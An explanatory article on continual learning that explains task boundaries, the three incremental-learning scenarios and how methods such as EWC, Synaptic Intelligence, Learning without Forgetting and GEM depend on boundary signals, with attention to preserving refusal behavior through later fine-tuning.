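# Task boundaries in continual learning and the retention of safety behavior

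## What do continual-learning researchers mean by a task and a task boundary?

Continual learning is the training of one model on data that arrives over time, so that the model keeps what it learned earlier. In most machine learning, engineers instead collect a dataset, shuffle it, train a neural network on all of it and freeze the result. When new data arrives, they tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*), which is expensive for a large network.

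Training on the new data alone would take far less computation, but it causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier learning. Each training step changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error on the current examples, without taking older examples into account. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and even a little training on the second set drastically damaged what the networks had learned from the first. These results contradicted Hinton and colleagues, who speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older learning.

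The usual toy example is Split MNIST. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides it into five parts with two digits each, so that a network trains on zeros and ones, then only on twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) trained a small network this way, with 2,000 steps per pair and the pairs drawn at random for each run. When tested on all ten digits afterwards, the network classified 19.89% of the test images correctly, about what it would score if it got the last two digits right and the other eight wrong. The same network reached 98.17% when trained for the same total number of steps on all ten digits mixed together, so the low score came from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity.

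The stream is the ordered sequence of data, which in Split MNIST is the whole run of images. A task is a segment of the stream that the experimenter treats as one thing to learn, here a pair of digits. A task boundary is the point in training where one task ends and the next begins, and Split MNIST has four of them. Task identity is the label for the task an input belongs to.

### When the task changes, and which task it is

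A training method can receive a signal at each task boundary, the task identity of each input, or both. An ordinary Split MNIST experiment provides both together, so they are easy to confuse.

A method can be given task boundaries without task identity, or the reverse. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on one pair of digits at a time and signals each change of pair. The experimenter then tests it on images of all ten digits, with no label showing which pair each image belongs to. The method had task boundaries during training but has no task identity at test time. Now suppose the zeros and ones are gradually replaced by twos and threes, and every image is tagged with the number of its pair. Each image has a task identity, but there is no single moment when the task changes.

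Task labels and boundary signals provide overlapping information. In a stream with clean breaks, the labels reveal the boundaries, since the label changes from 1 to 2 at the break. A boundary signal also lets a method number the tasks as they arrive, until an old task returns and is counted as new. Even a method with full information during training may face unlabelled inputs afterwards, and tracking tasks during training does not supply the missing labels.

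In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) turned these distinctions into a checklist for describing an experiment. It covers whether the task boundaries are well defined, whether the method has the task identity during training, whether it has the task identity at test time, and whether the tasks share output units. They also noticed that labels can reveal the task even when the method isn't told what it is. For example, if the network has a separate output unit for each of the ten digits, a batch of training images labeled only 2 and 3 identifies its task. When Zeno and colleagues trained only the output units whose labels appeared in the current batch, average accuracy on Split MNIST rose from about 20% to about 50%, using only information that earlier studies also had.

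### Three scenarios on the same digits

Early results often conflicted, and a method that excelled in one study could fail badly in the next. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) attributed much of this conflict to differences in test conditions. They sorted experiments into three scenarios by whether the network receives task identity at test time and, if not, whether it must infer it. The same five pairs of digits can be used in all three. The accuracies below come from the 2022 experiments. "Plain training" takes the pairs one at a time with no protection against forgetting, and "joint training" mixes all the data.

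| Scenario | Question at test time | Available in training | Available at test time | Plain training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This image is from the 0/1 pair: which of the two is it? | Boundaries and task identity | Task identity | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? (With pairs in counting order: even or odd?) | Boundaries and task identity | No task identity, and the answer does not require it | 60.13% | 98.59% |
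| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | Boundaries and task identity | No task identity, and the network must infer it | 19.89% | 98.17% |

The training column is the same in every row because the 2022 experiments gave the method all the information during training. The definition of domain-incremental learning doesn't specify what information a method has during training, so van de Ven and colleagues advise researchers to state it.

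They also give the three scenarios a compact notation. Let $X$ be the inputs, $C$ the set of tasks and $Y$ the possible answers within a task. Then the network has to learn

- task-incremental: $X \times C \to Y$
- domain-incremental: $X \to Y$
- class-incremental: $X \to C \times Y$

In task-incremental learning, the task label is part of the input. A designer can therefore give each task its own output units, or even its own network, which eliminates forgetting. A common comparison is learning several musical instruments, since a player can always see which one they are holding. In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same but the conditions change, as when someone learns to drive in different weather.

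Class-incremental learning is harder than the other scenarios. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) gives the example of a network that learns to tell a handwritten 1 from a 2, and in a later task a 7 from an 8. At test time it must also tell a 1 from a 7, though it never trained on the two together. Whether a method looks useful can depend on the scenario. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, scored 99.06% on the task-incremental version of Split MNIST and 20.64% on the class-incremental version.

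### Blurred transitions, and who draws the line

These experiments all had clear breaks between tasks during training. Van de Ven and Tolias warned in 2019 that without clear boundaries, their scenarios no longer applied and the learning problem might become much harder. Boundaries are convenient because an engineer can shuffle the data within a task and go over it several times. Many methods also rely on the boundary to know when to perform a maintenance step, such as saving a copy of the network.

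*Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018) does without known task boundaries. Its system receives a few examples at a time from a distribution that can change suddenly or gradually, with no signal when it does. In one experiment, a network learned to tell actors' faces apart while episodes of a television series played. In the strict sense, a task-free method receives neither task boundaries nor task identity, and "boundary-agnostic" means the same. "Task-agnostic" has several meanings. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues lists four, ranging from a missing task label at test time to the absence of any discrete tasks.

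Most task-free experiments do still have tasks underneath. Example number $i$ comes from a mixture,

$$x_i \sim \sum_t \pi_t(i)\, D_t$$

where $D_t$ is the data of task $t$ and $\pi_t(i)$ is the probability that this example comes from that task. In ordinary Split MNIST one of these probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0, and they swap at the boundary. In a blurred version, the midpoint of a transition might give 0.5 to the zeros and ones and 0.5 to the twos and threes. With this notation the 2022 paper extended the three scenarios to streams without sharp boundaries, so the earlier warning no longer stands as written. It also clears up a confusion of names: "task-based" and "task-free" describe how the training data arrives, whereas "task-incremental" means that task identity is available at test time.

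Besides mixing, Zeno and colleagues point out that a boundary can disappear because the data drifts, as when pictures of cheetahs slowly change into pictures of cats. A stream may also have a sharp boundary that the method isn't told about.

Researchers have long regarded blurred task boundaries as the realistic setting, though much of the experimental work has used other settings. *A continual learning survey* (2019) lists "no task boundaries" among the features of an ideal system but relaxes that requirement in its own experiments, which use known boundaries. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) uses a benchmark with gradual shifts, on the grounds that it better reflects deployment.

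Even when the transitions between tasks are blurred, someone has chosen which digits to pair. Nothing about handwritten digits requires grouping 0 with 1, or putting two digits in a task rather than five. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a stream has no tasks until someone divides it. They also find no single correct size for the pieces. The same movement could reasonably be treated as "locomotion", "running" or "extending a leg". Experimenters have run Split CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 classes, with anything from 2 to 50 classes per task, and researchers use the word "task" both for telling two digits apart and for a whole dataset of instructions for a language model.

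The cut matters even to someone whose method never uses it, because the standard measures of forgetting depend on it. One of them is backward transfer, which Adel defines as

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\left(A_{m,j} - A_{j,j}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tasks and $A_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. If a network scores 99% on zeros and ones just after learning them and 60% at the end of the stream, that task contributes minus 39 points to the sum. Without a task boundary, there is no defined point at which to measure the first score. Korte and colleagues conclude that these metrics require boundaries even when training doesn't. Moving a boundary can also change the score.

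For large language models, researchers usually treat the stages of development as the tasks: pre-training on a huge body of text, further training on specialised text, fine-tuning on particular jobs, and alignment, the training that shapes how the model should behave. Korte and colleagues object that these stages mix changes in the data with changes in the training objective. A switch to specialised text changes the data, whereas alignment changes the objective, so forgetting measured between stages has more than one possible cause. This matters for safety because developers make models safe largely through alignment.

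### Safety behavior

Safety behavior is trained behavior that should hold on every input, mainly refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Safety erosion happens when later training weakens this behavior. Even harmless data can cause it. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reports erosion in two 7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, sentiment labelling and code. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully.

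A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so researchers also look at over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Definitions of safety do not always account for over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues expect a safe model to comply with ordinary prompts, but their formal criterion covers only prompts that are harmful or need careful handling, so a model that refused everything would pass it.

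Alssum and colleagues treat safety training as the first task and the customer's fine-tuning data as the second so that they can apply continual-learning methods. This gives a clear boundary between the tasks, and every method built for Split MNIST can use it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues instead that such methods aim to preserve learned tasks, and that preserving alignment is a distinct problem.

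In the digits example, what a network learned from zeros and ones matters when the input is a zero or a one, and in the task-incremental version a designer can set it aside for every other input. Refusal, by contrast, has to hold while the model solves equations, writes code, or does whatever it learns to do from next month's training data. Continual-learning methods protect what a network learned in one segment of the stream from what it learns in the next, which leaves open how they should protect a behavior that belongs to no single task.

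## Which training methods need to be told when a task ends?

The best-known methods for reducing forgetting all save something at the end of a task to use in later training: the weights, a score for how much each weight matters, a frozen copy of the network, or a file of examples. The timing matters because once the next task begins, the weights that suit the old data start to change, and the data itself is often gone.

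These methods date from 2016 to 2018, and their developers tested them on small networks, mostly with images. Researchers still use them as the standard baselines.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network learns task B, a penalty pulls each weight back towards its value after task A. The pull is stronger for weights that task A depends on more.

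The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Treat training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$ given the data. With data $D_A$ from the first task and $D_B$ from the second,

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on task B with its sign flipped. The last term doesn't contain $\theta$, so it doesn't affect training. The middle term contains everything task A contributes, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network.

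EWC therefore uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces an unknown distribution with a bell curve around its peak. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, goes through the steps. Let $\theta^*_A$ be the weights at the end of training on task A, and expand the middle term around them:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta^*_A)$$

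Here $g$ is the slope at $\theta^*_A$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. If training has converged, $\theta^*_A$ is a minimum, so $g$ is zero and only the quadratic term remains. $H$ is too large to store for a big network. EWC substitutes the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the predictions depend on each weight, and keeps one number $F_i$ per weight, ignoring how weights interact. A tunable strength $\lambda$ replaces the number of examples. The loss for task B becomes

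$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compute the Fisher information at each task switch and store the weights at that moment, $\theta^*_{A,i}$, as the anchor. The derivation explains this timing, because the slope term disappears only at a minimum and the Fisher information matches the curvature only where the network already predicts task A well. Computing the Fisher information also requires inputs from task A.

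In one experiment, each task scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits in its own fixed way. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved performance on task A but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn task B. With EWC, the network learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that networks forgot much less with EWC than with plain training, though they learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

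Even when computed at the right moment, the Fisher information is an imperfect guide to which weights matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single Atari game. Some of these changes should have had no effect on the network's output according to the Fisher information, but they hurt its score as much as changes to weights with low but nonzero Fisher information. EWC therefore underestimated the importance of some weights it left unprotected.

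Software can detect the boundary instead of a person. In another experiment, an agent learned ten Atari games in a random order with repeat visits, and a separate module inferred from the screen which game was running. The agent learned several games with EWC but never more than one without it, and giving it the true game labels improved the result only modestly. Atari games look very different, though, so the switches are easy to detect.

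### What a late boundary protects

A simple example is a model with two weights that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and whose loss is half the squared error. Under the usual assumption that the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the Fisher information for weight $i$ is the average of $x_i^2$ over the task's inputs. Weight $i$ therefore matters more to a task when $x_i^2$ is larger on average.

Task A has the input $(2, 0)$ and the correct answer 2, and task B has the input $(1, 2)$ and the correct answer 6. Training on task A from $(0, 0)$ gives the weights $(1, 0)$. Plain training on task B then moves $w_2$ twice as fast as $w_1$ and stops at $(2, 2)$. The model now answers task B correctly, but it answers 4 on task A instead of 2. This forgetting was avoidable, since the weights $(1, 2.5)$ solve both tasks.

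The table compares plain training with three versions of EWC, all with $\lambda = 1$. "Halfway" means the boundary signal arrives after training on task B has moved the weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.5, 1)$.

| When EWC saves | Anchor | Fisher information | Final weights | Answer on A (correct: 2) | Answer on B (correct: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | None | (2, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| At the end of task A | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 2.5) | 2 | 6 |
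| Halfway through B, using B's input | (1.5, 1) | (1, 4) | (2.33, 1.42) | 4.67 | 5.17 |
| Halfway through B, using a saved input from A | (1.5, 1) | (4, 0) | (1.5, 2.25) | 3 | 6 |

With the boundary in the right place, EWC holds $w_1$ at 1 and leaves $w_2$ free, and the model solves both tasks.

In the third row, EWC measures importance on the current data, which comes from task B. It protects $w_2$ four times as strongly as $w_1$, although task A never used $w_2$. Training on task B then makes half of its remaining progress through $w_1$, the only weight task A uses, compared with a fifth under plain training. Both answers are worse than with no protection. Raising $\lambda$ above 3 would make the answer on task A better than under plain training, but push the answer on task B below 4.5.

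A saved input from task A lets EWC recompute the Fisher information, but it does not recover the anchor, which is the set of weight values at the end of task A. EWC then protects the right weight but holds it near the wrong value, and the penalty opposes any later correction. In a deep network, even the recomputed Fisher information would be somewhat off, because it depends on the current weights as well as the inputs.

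If the signal arrives early, halfway through task A at $(0.5, 0)$, the penalty pulls $w_1$ back towards 0.5 while the model is still training on task A. The weight settles at 0.75, so the model never finishes learning task A.

### Computing the Fisher information

The exact definition averages over the old inputs and over the labels that the trained network itself would predict:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta = \theta^*_A}\right)^2\right]$$

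Computing the Fisher information exactly takes one gradient for every possible label of every example. This is slow, so programmers take shortcuts. Some draw a single label from the network's predictions. Others use only the correct label, which gives the "empirical Fisher". The popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, probably because PyTorch makes individual gradients awkward to obtain. Papers rarely state which version they used, according to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025).

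He compared the versions on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five pairs, with task identity available at test time. Averaged over 30 runs, the exact computation reached 84.91% accuracy, a sampled label 83.77%, the batched shortcut 83.38% and the empirical Fisher 83.28%. Plain training reached 69.53%. All the versions thus prevent most of the forgetting, and their accuracies differ by less than two points. The best value of $\lambda$ varies far more between versions. On Split MNIST they tied at about 99%, but the batched shortcut required a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact computation did. A $\lambda$ copied from a paper that used a different version can therefore make the protection far too strong or too weak.

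The exact computation on only 500 old examples scored 84.57% and took about two thirds of the total training time. So EWC can work with a small sample of the old data at the boundary, which a developer could set aside in advance. The anchor is harder to recover afterwards. Regular backups of the weights would help only if someone could tell which one was the last before the change.

Newer variants also compute the Fisher information when a task ends. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, adapts EWC to image generators and replaces the one-number-per-weight simplification with a richer approximation, but it still uses the weights from the end of the previous task.

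### Online EWC

With more than two tasks, the original EWC applies several penalties at once. As van de Ven and Tolias describe it, each finished task adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards their values directly after that task, using Fisher information from the same point. Storage grows with each task if the penalties stay separate.

Huszár also objects that separate penalties count early data twice. The weights after task B already reflect the penalty for task A, so a penalty centred on them includes task A's influence. Keeping task A's separate penalty as well therefore favours the earliest tasks. Careful tuning of $\lambda$ for each task can hide this bias in experiments. He proposes a single penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, with the Fisher information summed over all tasks so far.

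Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned this into online EWC by adding a decay factor $\gamma$ below 1. After task $k$, the stored importance becomes

$$F^*_k = \gamma F^*_{k-1} + F_k$$

and the weights at that moment replace the old anchor. During the next task, the penalty uses $\gamma F^*_k$. Storage stays constant, and old tasks fade gradually to make room for new ones. The cost is that no anchor remains at the weights that suited the older tasks, so the network remembers those tasks less well. Each move of the anchor also accepts whatever drift has occurred since the last one.

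Despite its name, online EWC acts only at task boundaries. It doesn't need to know which task it is training on, because it treats a returning task like any other. Schwarz and colleagues argue that detecting a boundary is much easier than identifying a task, since a shift in simple statistics, such as the rewards in a game, is often enough.

The decay depends on the number of boundaries, not on the amount of training between them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a task's importance falls to 35% of its original value by the tenth task after it. If a developer splits the same data into twice as many tasks, the importance falls to about 12% over the same stretch.

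### Importance without the Fisher information

Synaptic Intelligence measures importance during training, with no separate pass over the data at the end. At every step it multiplies the slope of the loss for each weight by that weight's change, which estimates how much the change reduced the loss. A running total $\omega_i$ records these contributions. When the task ends, the method converts the totals into penalty strengths:

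$$\Omega_i = \sum_{\text{finished tasks}} \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the distance weight $i$ moved between the start and end of the task, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is $c\sum_i \Omega_i(\theta_i - \tilde\theta_i)^2$, where $c$ is its strength and $\tilde\theta$ is the weights at the end of the previous task.

The method in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) updates the running totals continuously, but it updates the penalty strengths and the anchor only when a task ends, and then resets the totals to zero. Without a boundary, the totals keep growing and the penalty never starts. In *Task-Free Continual Learning*, Aljundi and colleagues count Synaptic Intelligence among the methods that depend on known boundaries.

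In the two-weight model, continuous measurement still doesn't correct for a late boundary. During task A, $w_1$ moves a distance of 1 and accounts for the whole fall in the loss, from 2 to 0. If $\xi$ is negligible, the penalty strength is 2 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$. With $c = 1$, this is exactly the EWC penalty from the second row of the table. If the boundary arrives halfway through task B, the strengths are about 1.7 for $w_1$ and 7.5 for $w_2$, because the totals now include progress on task B.

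Synaptic Intelligence also has a weakness with pre-trained networks. A weight that the network relies on heavily may hardly move during further training, which keeps its importance total low. *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) raised this problem for image networks, and it seems at least as relevant to language models, which almost always start from a pre-trained network.

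Their own method, Memory Aware Synapses, measures how much the network's output changes when a weight changes:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

where $f(x_k;\theta)$ is the network's output for example $k$. The loss doesn't appear in this formula. Near a minimum the slopes of the loss approach zero, which makes them an awkward measure of importance at precisely the moment when a task ends, whereas the slopes of the output have no such problem.

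Memory Aware Synapses computes importance without the correct answers, so a developer can use unlabelled inputs, including those the network receives in use. It therefore depends less on the old training data than EWC does, but the importance scores should still be computed with the weights that training on the old task produced. After each task, the standard version adds the new scores to the old ones and moves the anchor to the current weights. A later online version uses plateaus in the loss, rather than supplied task boundaries, to decide when to update.

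### Learning without Forgetting

The penalties so far restrict the weights, but a network can also preserve its old behavior with different weights. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, restrict the outputs instead. Before training on a new task begins, their method runs the current network on all the new images and records its answers for the old tasks. The network at that moment is the reference model, a frozen copy whose outputs the new network has to match. Training then minimises

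$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} - \lambda_o \sum_j y'_j \log \hat{y}'_j$$

plus ordinary weight decay. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $y'_j$ is the reference model's probability for old label $j$, and $\hat{y}'_j$ is the current network's probability. Both sets of probabilities are first evened out somewhat, so that unlikely labels also count.

The method's main attraction is that it needs no old data. But the recording has to happen before the first training step on the new task, because that step changes the network, and a reference model taken later preserves any damage already done. The method also adds a new set of output units for each task, so someone has to signal that a new task has arrived.

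Matching outputs on new inputs does not guarantee the same behavior on old ones. In the two-weight model, the weights after task A output 1 on task B's input. The weights $(3, -1)$ also output 1 there, but they output 6 on task A, where the correct answer is 2. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may represent the old task poorly, though in their experiments the method still preserved much of the old performance. A-LTM is a nearly identical method developed at the same time. In experiments with it, plain fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than Li and Hoiem saw, and its developers concluded that keeping old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks, because they started with a large dataset and added small ones, while the A-LTM experiments did the reverse.

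### Gradient methods with stored examples

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) keeps some old examples and uses them to check every training step. In the version by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, each example arrives with a task label, and the method files recent examples under that label. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the current example and $g_k$ the gradient on the stored examples of an earlier task $k$. Training moves the weights a small distance in the direction $-g$. This raises the loss on task $k$ if the two gradients point in conflicting directions, meaning that their inner product is negative. GEM therefore requires

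$$g^\top g_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for every earlier task } k$$

and if a step violates this, GEM replaces $g$ with the nearest gradient that satisfies every constraint.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each with digits rotated by a different angle, using 1,000 examples per task and one pass through the data. GEM averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 55% for EWC and 53% for plain training. The comparison favours GEM somewhat, since EWC keeps no old examples. On a 20-task version of CIFAR-100, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

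GEM has no anchor that could be misplaced, but a missing boundary still damages its memory. It stores the most recent examples for each task label, so if the data changes and the label doesn't, new examples replace the old ones. GEM also protects only tasks with earlier labels, so the old task, which shares the current label, is unprotected even before its examples are gone.

Checking every earlier task at every step is slow. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) introduced a cheaper version, Averaged GEM, which pools the stored examples of all earlier tasks. It draws a random batch from the pool and computes one reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the update:

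$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

Otherwise it leaves $g$ unchanged. As *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) explains, this relaxes GEM's separate constraints into one constraint on the average loss. The loss on one old task can therefore rise as long as the average across old tasks does not.

The guarantee is also only first-order, because it approximates the loss as linear over each step. After a step of size $\alpha$ along $-\tilde g$, the loss on the sampled batch changes by roughly $-\alpha\, g_{\text{ref}}^\top \tilde g$. This estimate is zero after a projection, but it omits the curvature of the loss.

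The two-weight model shows how much that can matter. Suppose A-GEM stores task A's example and starts on task B from $(1, 0)$. The loss on task A is at its minimum there, so $g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and A-GEM detects no conflict. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to $(1.5, 1)$, which changes the answer on task A from 2 to 3. From then on A-GEM detects the conflict and blocks further change to $w_1$, but it doesn't undo the first step. With a step size of 0.01, the final answer on task A is 2.1.

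The guarantee covers only the stored examples. It extends to the rest of the old task if those examples represent the task well, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato explicitly assume.

A-GEM's projection runs at every step, so it doesn't need a task boundary. The boundary only determines which examples belong in the pool. If the pool also contained examples from the current task, $g_{\text{ref}}$ would point closer to the current gradient and A-GEM would detect fewer conflicts. Other methods, such as Dark Experience Replay (2020), fill their memory without using task labels.

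| Method | What fires at the boundary | What breaks if the boundary is missing or misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Computes the Fisher information on the finished task and saves the current weights as an anchor | Missing: no penalty. Late: the anchor includes damage, and the penalty may protect the wrong weights. Early: the penalty holds back unfinished learning |
| Online EWC | Adds the new Fisher information to a decayed total and moves the single anchor | As for EWC. Extra boundaries also make older tasks fade faster |
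| Synaptic Intelligence | Converts running totals into penalty strengths, moves the anchor and resets the totals | Missing: the penalty never starts. Late: progress on the new task counts as importance for the old one |
| Memory Aware Synapses | Measures how sensitive the output is to each weight and moves the anchor | Missing: no penalty. Late: the anchor includes damage, even if suitable inputs are still available |
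| Learning without Forgetting | Freezes a reference model and records its outputs on the new data | Missing: no outputs to match. Late: the reference model has already forgotten something |
| GEM | Opens a new file of examples and adds a constraint for the finished task | Missing: new examples replace old ones, and no constraint covers the old task |
| A-GEM | Adds the finished task's examples to the pool that supplies the reference gradient | Missing: the pool omits the old task, or mixes in current examples that hide conflicts |

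## Which methods need to know the task at test time, and could safety be handled that way?

The methods in the previous section all try to keep one set of weights good at every task. Another family of methods gives each task its own weights and switches between them. These methods can eliminate forgetting, as long as every input comes with the right task label.

### A separate part for each task

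The simplest design is a multi-head network, in which all tasks share the body of the network and each has its own output units, or head. Training on twos and threes leaves the head for zeros and ones unchanged but alters the shared body, so that head receives different features from those it was trained on. That is why plain training on Split MNIST fell well short of joint training even when the network was given the task identity at test time.

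Progressive networks protect the body too. Each new task gets a new column of layers that can read from the frozen columns of earlier tasks, so the network grows with every task. PackNet instead fits the tasks into a network of fixed size. After training on a task, it removes the smallest weights, briefly retrains the rest and freezes them. The freed weights go to the next task, and a stored mask records which weights each task may use. HAT, short for "hard attention to the task", learns masks over the network's units and keeps later training from changing the connections between units that earlier tasks rely on. Both PackNet and HAT eventually run out of free capacity.

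With language models, developers usually freeze the whole pre-trained model and train something small for each task. One option is a soft prompt, a short run of trained vectors placed before the input. Another is a LoRA adapter, which adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$ and trains only those two. In both cases the output for task $t$ has the form

$$y = F(x;\ \theta_0,\ \theta_t)$$

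where $\theta_0$ is the frozen model and $\theta_t$ is the part that belongs to task $t$. Training on a later task changes neither, so the answers on task $t$ stay exactly as they were.

The two-weight model from the previous section shows what the task label contributes. Suppose we freeze the weights at $(1, 0)$ after task A and train a separate addition for task B. The addition comes out as $(1, 2)$, which gives total weights of $(2, 2)$ and the correct answer of 6 on task B. The model still gives the correct answer of 2 on task A, but only if the label is right and the addition is switched off. If the label is wrong and the addition stays on, the answer is 4, the same error that plain training caused.

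### When the choice is wrong

Identifying an input's task is hard even for methods designed to do it. DualPrompt uses task labels to train one prompt per task, then picks a prompt at test time by comparing the image with each prompt's stored key. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* reports that on CIFAR-100, DualPrompt picked the right task's prompt less than half the time on average.

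The harm from a wrong choice depends on how differently the parts behave, and it can be small. In a task-free experiment in the same paper, choosing among ten prompts by similarity gave a final accuracy of 82.12%, choosing at random gave 81.85%, and using a single prompt for everything gave 82.38%. The ten prompts had hardly specialised, so it made little difference which one the network used.

In *GRID*, Tiwari, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 15 text tasks in sequence, including sentiment, topic and reading comprehension. They point out that leading prompt-per-task methods report near-zero forgetting because the experimenter supplies the task identity at test time. Without it, one of these methods, ProgPrompt, answered "4.0" when asked whether one sentence follows from another, which is not a valid answer for that task.

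### Inferring the task from the input

GRID, the method Tiwari and colleagues propose, merges prompts that seem redundant, which leaves about five out of 15, and places all the remaining ones before every input instead of picking one. To prevent stray answers, it identifies the type of task from the input and a list of candidate labels, using simple rules first and a small language model if those fail. It then rewrites vague labels such as 0 and 1 as meaningful words and allows the model to output only words from the resulting list.

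Backward transfer on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, averaged over six task orders, was −0.74 for ProgPrompt, −0.67 for its successor SHLPT and −0.42 for GRID. These figures are more useful as a ranking than as literal losses. The same table gives final accuracies of around 80%, and a model that had lost 74 points on its earlier tasks would have had to start above 100% to average that, so backward transfer and accuracy must come from different measurements.

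Most of GRID's improvement comes from restricting the output. On the smaller T5-large model, backward transfer was −0.35 without prompt merging, but fell to −0.69 when the output restriction was removed as well, about as bad as ProgPrompt. The list of allowed answers gives a strong hint about the task, as the digit labels did in the experiments by Zeno and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method where answers are open-ended. In a harder test with mathematics and tool-selection tasks, GRID improved backward transfer from −35.1 to −25.3 points on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but only from −6.1 to −5.1 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

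A safe chat model can't rely on such a list because its answers are open-ended, and the same request may call for a recipe, a warning or a refusal.

SETA, introduced by Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*, needs no list of labels. For each task, it selects the blocks of weights with the largest gradients and trains changes to those blocks, which form an "expert". When the task ends, the expert freezes, except for blocks that a later task appears to use in the same way. Those become shared experts, and a penalty similar to EWC's keeps them near their earlier values. At test time, every expert contributes to every token (a word or piece of a word), in an amount set by its own gate:

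$$y = W_0x + \sum_k \sigma(w_k^\top x + b_k)\,\Delta W_k\,x$$

Here $W_0$ is the original weight matrix, $\Delta W_k$ is the change stored in expert $k$, and $\sigma$ maps the gate's score to a value between 0 and 1. The gates don't have to sum to 1, so raising one expert's gate doesn't lower another's.

Siddika and colleagues tested SETA on eight tasks, including Python code, science questions and meeting summaries, with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. SETA's backward transfer was between −1.3 and −2.2 points, compared with −4.6 to −6.3 for the strongest competitor and −8 to −12 for a single LoRA adapter trained on the tasks in turn. Its final scores, averaged over two runs, were 1.1 to 1.7 points above the strongest competitor's.

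The researchers also replaced SETA's gates with other rules for combining the experts. These scores come from a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the standard settings:

| How the model chooses experts | Final score |
|---|---|
| SETA's own gates | 49.16% |
| The true task identity | 49.21% |
| Only the expert with the strongest gate | 32.53% |

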